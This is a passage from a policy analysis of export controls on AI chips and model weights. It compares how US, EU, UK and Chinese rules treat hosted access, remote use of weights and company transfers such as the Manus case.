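Sellers and data centres will have to do much of the enforcement themselves. BIS expects them to check their customers' direct and indirect ownership, which is easy for Tencent but harder for a new Singapore company with Chinese investors, or one whose founders have moved its headquarters from Beijing. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they cannot tell from the racks who has logged in. A front company can also rent chips in its own name and pass the access on. The phrase "direct or indirect" covers that arrangement, but a supplier that has made honest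 enquiries and found nothing probably lacks the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement.

Days before the rule, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. One response was that this would "definitely hurt business". A revenue test is simple to check, but it measures something different from section 744.24. A large provider could earn only a tenth of its revenue from China and still rent out thousands of chips to customers there.

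Smuggling makes the problem worse, since nobody can supervise the remote use of a chip that has disappeared. American officials are investigating Megaspeed. Johnson reports that the company made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia for chips, some of which may have gone to China. The licence requirement for the five countries at least gives BIS a chance to examine a buyer before the chips leave. The government also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under American export rules, though using either against a partner such as Singapore would hurt both sides.

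BIS has publicly distanced itself from the rule it must enforce. Its press release describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments, which ECRA allows, so its licensing officers will have to decide what "linked" and "indirect" mean while providers are applying for licences.

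## How the European Union, the United Kingdom and China treat weights and access

Under the EAR, an American company that keeps a closed model on servers in the United States and answers prompts from a customer abroad probably exports nothing, because the model never leaves the country. The European Union, the United Kingdom and China define exports differently, so the same service might count as an export under their rules. A government can treat the service as a controlled export of the model only if the model is a controlled item and the customer's use of it counts as an export.

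### Are weights on the European and British lists?

The EU's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) applies in all 27 member states, whose national authorities issue the licences. In a 2025 update of its control list, the EU wrote that it decides what to list within the framework of internationally agreed controls, including the Wassenaar Arrangement's. No international regime is known to have agreed on an entry for model weights, and the United States adopted its entry, 4E091, alone. The EU list therefore probably has no general entry for weights. The same is probably true of the British list, which grew out of EU law. A model built for hacking might still fall under the intrusion-software entries, which both lists took from Wassenaar.

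If the two systems did add weights, the British definition of technology would fit them slightly better. The UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, guidance updated in March 2021, defines technology in Britain as information necessary for the development, production or use of "goods or software", and weights are information for running a program. The EU definition, which it also gives, mentions only goods. The difference may not matter much in practice, because "goods" in export law do not have to be physical, according to IHK Siegen's *Software Exportkontrolle*, a German chamber of commerce guide based on leaflets from the licensing authority BAFA.

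The EU and the UK both exempt technology in the public domain, and restrictions that arise only from copyright do not remove the exemption. A developer that lets people download its weights but forbids them to redistribute copies may lose the American exclusion for published material. It could keep the European and British exemptions if the ban rests on copyright alone. That may be hard to show, because copyright may not cover weights. If it does not, the ban is an ordinary contract term.

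The British exemption is narrower in other ways. The UK government does not consider technology public if people need a password to access it, so weights behind a free account might not qualify. A British researcher also needs a licence to send controlled technology to a foreign reviewer before publication, while the EAR generally do not require one.

### What "making available" means in EU law

Under the EU regulation, a company exports software or technology when it transmits either one electronically to a destination outside the Union. The definition also includes "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people outside the Union. BIS uses comparable wording only for encryption software, but the EU applies it to all software and technology.

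A French company that gives a customer in Singapore an account on its chatbot has clearly made a service available. A regulator could argue that the company has also made the model available, because the customer can use the model all day, and that lawmakers would not have needed the phrase "making available" if they had meant only transmission.

The company has the better argument. The phrase refers to making the software or technology itself available in electronic form, which most naturally means files that someone can open or copy. The phrase is not redundant on this reading, because it covers a file that a company puts on a server in Paris for a foreign partner, even before the partner downloads it.

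German guides fit this reading because they tie export to access, and a chatbot customer has no permission to retrieve the weights. *Leitfaden Cloud Computing* (2020), from BDLI, the aerospace industry's trade association, treats data on a German server as exported when someone abroad can retrieve it, and notes that permission to retrieve it is enough. *Nutzung von Cloud-Diensten im Kontext des Außenwirtschaftsrechts* (2025), a leaflet from OVGU, the university in Magdeburg, likewise treats content as exported when people from non-EU countries can access it.

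For the weights themselves, however, the German approach is stricter than the American one. If a laboratory in Munich gives an engineer in Bangalore access to its weight files, it has already made them available, even if he never logs in. BIS, by contrast, has said that theoretical or potential access is not a release. The Magdeburg leaflet seems more cautious than the regulation's definition requires. It refers to people *from* non-EU countries, which could include an Indian engineer working in Munich, while the regulation refers to people *outside* the Union.

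The definition does not mention software that customers use without downloading it, and the regulation has no counterpart to BIS's 2014 advisory opinion. In recital 11, EU lawmakers only suggested general licences or harmonised interpretations for certain transmissions, such as those to a cloud. Two months after the regulation took effect, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2021) asked the European Commission for guidelines. It wanted fewer licence requirements where a cloud provider does not need to read a customer's data and will not, and it wanted to know who the exporter is in different cloud arrangements.

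The regulation partly settles who the exporter is, because it defines the exporter as whoever decides to transmit the item or make it available. If a Singaporean firm trains a model on rented chips in Frankfurt and downloads the weights, the firm presumably makes that decision and is therefore the exporter. Under BIS's 2009 letter, nobody would be the exporter in the equivalent American case.

### European controls on surveillance tools and technical assistance

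An item that is not on the European list may still need a licence. Bird & Bird's *New EU export controls* describes a catch-all control on unlisted cyber-surveillance items. It covers items specially designed for covert surveillance that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious human-rights violations. Exporters must investigate how a customer may use these items and notify the authorities if they find a use of this kind. They need a licence if the authorities warn them of such a use.

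This control could cover a model that a company fine-tuned to pick dissidents out of intercepted messages. A general chatbot can also analyse messages, but it is not specially designed for covert surveillance. Because the control applies to exports, a company that kept the surveillance model on its own servers could again argue that it had not made the model available.

The rule on *technical assistance* could apply to hosted models more directly, because assistance is a service and can consist of advice sent electronically. A European company might need a licence if a foreign weapons laboratory used its model to get instructions for repairing a listed machine tool. The rule covers only assistance related to listed items and intended for weapons or certain military uses, and it applies only if the authorities have warned the provider or the provider is aware of the use. According to Hughes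 Hubbard's *The new EU dual-use regulation enters into force*, a provider that knows of such a use must tell its national authority, which decides whether to require a licence. A company with millions of users would seldom know of such a use, and it could also dispute whether an automatic reply counts as assistance by the company.

The EU rule on technical assistance covers help given inside the Union to non-residents who are there temporarily. Hughes Hubbard compares this to the American deemed export rule, but notes that the American rule requires a release of technology. The EU rule could therefore cover help given to a visiting engineer in Paris who never sees a controlled file.

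Some German institutions apply the same idea to computing power. Universität Heidelberg's *Vorgaben des Außenwirtschaftsrechts zur Nutzung von Cloud-Diensten* advises staff that export controls apply in principle when they use supercomputers to provide technical support for dual-use items to people in or from non-EU countries. By contrast, BIS generally left rented computing capacity uncontrolled in its 2009 letter.

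### British rules follow the user's location

The UK government comes closest to answering the question about prompts. In one of its examples, "Company H" offers controlled design software for aircraft flight-control systems as a service on its intranet. People need no licence to use the software, but they may need one to access or download the resulting data overseas if the data contains controlled technology.

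This is almost the position BIS took in 2014, though the British government is clearer about outputs. A London developer could answer a prompt from Tokyo without exporting its model, but might need a licence if the reply contained controlled missile technology. The government's example concerns an intranet and predates public use of chatbots, so a court might hesitate to apply it to a service with millions of customers. The same reasoning would apply, though, because those customers do not obtain the program either.

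The main difference from American law is that British controls generally depend on where the recipient is, not on their nationality. A Chinese engineer can work on a London company's weights in its London office without an export licence, unless the work relates to weapons of mass destruction outside the country. American law treats such access as a possible deemed export. If a British colleague opens the same files on holiday in Spain, the company has transferred them to Spain and needs a licence for any that are controlled.

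The UK government also disregards where the server is. In one example, "Company G" needs no licence to store naval gun designs abroad because only its employees in the UK can open them. A British AI company could use the same reasoning to run its model in a Singapore data centre without a licence, sending replies to customers there while letting only staff in Britain open the weights. The government recommends encryption and access controls, but its rule, unlike BIS's exemption for encrypted storage, does not require the weights to stay encrypted.

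The owner of the technology does not need a licence merely because the cloud service has administrators abroad, as long as the owner has protected the files and the administrators are not the intended recipients. If the owner deliberately gives them access, it needs a licence. The government holds the owner responsible, not the cloud provider, even when the provider decides who gets access on the owner's behalf.

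One British example looks less helpful to companies that give customers API keys. "Company F" has digital tokens, stored in the UK, that switch on the encryption functions of security equipment. It needs a licence for each country from which its travelling employees access the tokens. But those tokens activate equipment that someone already has, whereas an API key gives access to something closer to Company H's service.

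### China's proposed entries for large models

China's commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies whose export they prohibit or allow only with permission. The prohibited technologies range from rare-earth processing and spacecraft control to the production of Xuan paper, which calligraphers use, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The ministries may act to protect the public interest or public morality as well as national security, so they do not need to show that a technology has a military use. They first added some AI technologies in 2020, including methods for recommending content to users, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok.

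On October 16, 2026, the ministries proposed adding 23 more AI technologies, in an announcement reprinted in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). They invited comments until November 15. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
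- It ranks among the world's ten most capable models.

The computing threshold is the same as in 4E091, but the other tests would cover models that 4E091 missed. A model with 2 trillion weights that uses only a small fraction of them for each token can stay well below the computing threshold, but it would still need a licence because of its size. The ranking test would also cover small, efficient models, and it would not need updating as training methods improve. It is also the hardest to apply, because rankings differ and a model could need a licence in March but not in May.

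荣 lists Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the draft's exemption for technology already in the public domain would not cover it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. It is exempt because DeepSeek has published the weights.

Some entries depend on a model's training data or purpose, not its size. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, says the ministries would ban exports of models trained on the country's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". They would also ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for discovering software flaws with AI. BIS, by contrast, does not control information about discovering a flaw.

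### Which uses abroad would need a Chinese licence?

The Commerce Ministry explained its approach in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers to reporters. The test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. The ministry applied the test as follows:

| How a Chinese developer supplies a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
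| Foreign customers use it through an API, an app, a website or hosted software | Outside the controls |
| The developer deploys it locally for a customer abroad | Needs a licence |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| A lightweight version runs on a user's own device | Outside the controls |

The draft therefore does not cover hosted access, even to China's most advanced closed models. The exclusion of lightweight versions is harder to reconcile with the ministry's test, because a model that runs on a phone in Paris has left China. The ministry may have excluded these versions because small models matter less, or to protect sales of ordinary products.

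The exclusion of hosted access also seems to be a policy choice. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that in July Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. Three months later the ministries proposed to leave such access open, which would let Chinese developers keep selling abroad.

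The rules for open-weight releases differ from those in the United States. Models already in the public domain would be exempt, but a developer that wanted to publish a new restricted model would need an automatic licence, which the ministry promises to grant almost as soon as the developer reports the release. This requirement resembles the American rule that once required people to notify the government when they posted encryption code. It places little burden on the developer but gives officials a chance to intervene before anyone can download the weights.

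An interim registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. According to 玉渊谭天, by October 23 DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then published models and licensed them overseas. The phrase "use abroad" could be read on its own to include an API contract, so Chinese developers depend on the ministry's explanation, much as American cloud companies depend on BIS's letters.

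### Manus and the transfer of a whole company

Exporters must also register when the owner or actual controller of a domestic technology becomes foreign. The ministries added this requirement after a dispute over Manus, a company that makes an AI agent. According to 荣, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for at least $2 billion.

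In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine Meta's acquisition of Manus under the country's laws on export controls, technology exports and outbound investment, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*. Officials reportedly considered whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore before the sale. The difficulty, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*, was that the asset was a team, a system and practical know-how rather than a conventional product.

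The government never had to settle that question publicly, because on April 27 China's planning agency blocked the purchase under its rules for reviewing foreign investment. Zhou (2026) writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported ban under those rules on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector. Manus announced in August that the deal was cancelled.

Investment review let the government undo the sale without deciding what Manus had exported, but it was a weaker threat than export controls. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* pointed out that neither company was in China, so it was unclear how officials could enforce an order to sell shares or assets. It also noted that violating export controls can bring criminal liability.

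The new trigger would make a similar sale easier to detect if the company were still in China. It would help less once a company had moved, because it refers to *domestic* technology and the buyer could argue that the technology was already Singaporean. The ministry would then have to show that the earlier move was a transfer of ownership or a licence for use abroad.

### The same model under four definitions

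The table shows whether each transaction is an export of the model, assuming that the weights are a controlled item. It does not cover sanctions or end-use controls.

| | Words that matter most | A customer abroad sends prompts | The developer runs a copy on its own server abroad | A foreign engineer opens the weights at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Actual shipment or transmission"; "release" | Probably not | Probably | Yes, if the weights are technology |
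| European Union | "Making available" electronically | Probably not, but less settled | Yes | No, though technical-assistance rules may apply |
| United Kingdom | Transfer to a person or place outside the UK | No, on the government's reasoning | No, if only people in the UK can open it | No, apart from weapons-related work |
| China | Movement from inside China to abroad | No, according to the ministry | Yes, but an automatic licence may be available | Not a listed trigger for registration |

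The American definition stands out mainly because of the deemed export rule. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Commerce's June 2026 order distinguished between Americans and foreigners because export law does, not because officials wanted to cut off Europe. British ministers who wanted to restrict access to a London company's hosted model would need a power that the 2021 guidance does not suggest they have. If they controlled access by the user's location, as British export law generally does, a French student in London could keep using the model while a British citizen in Paris could not. The company could enforce most of this by checking IP addresses, without asking for passports, although some users would disguise their location.
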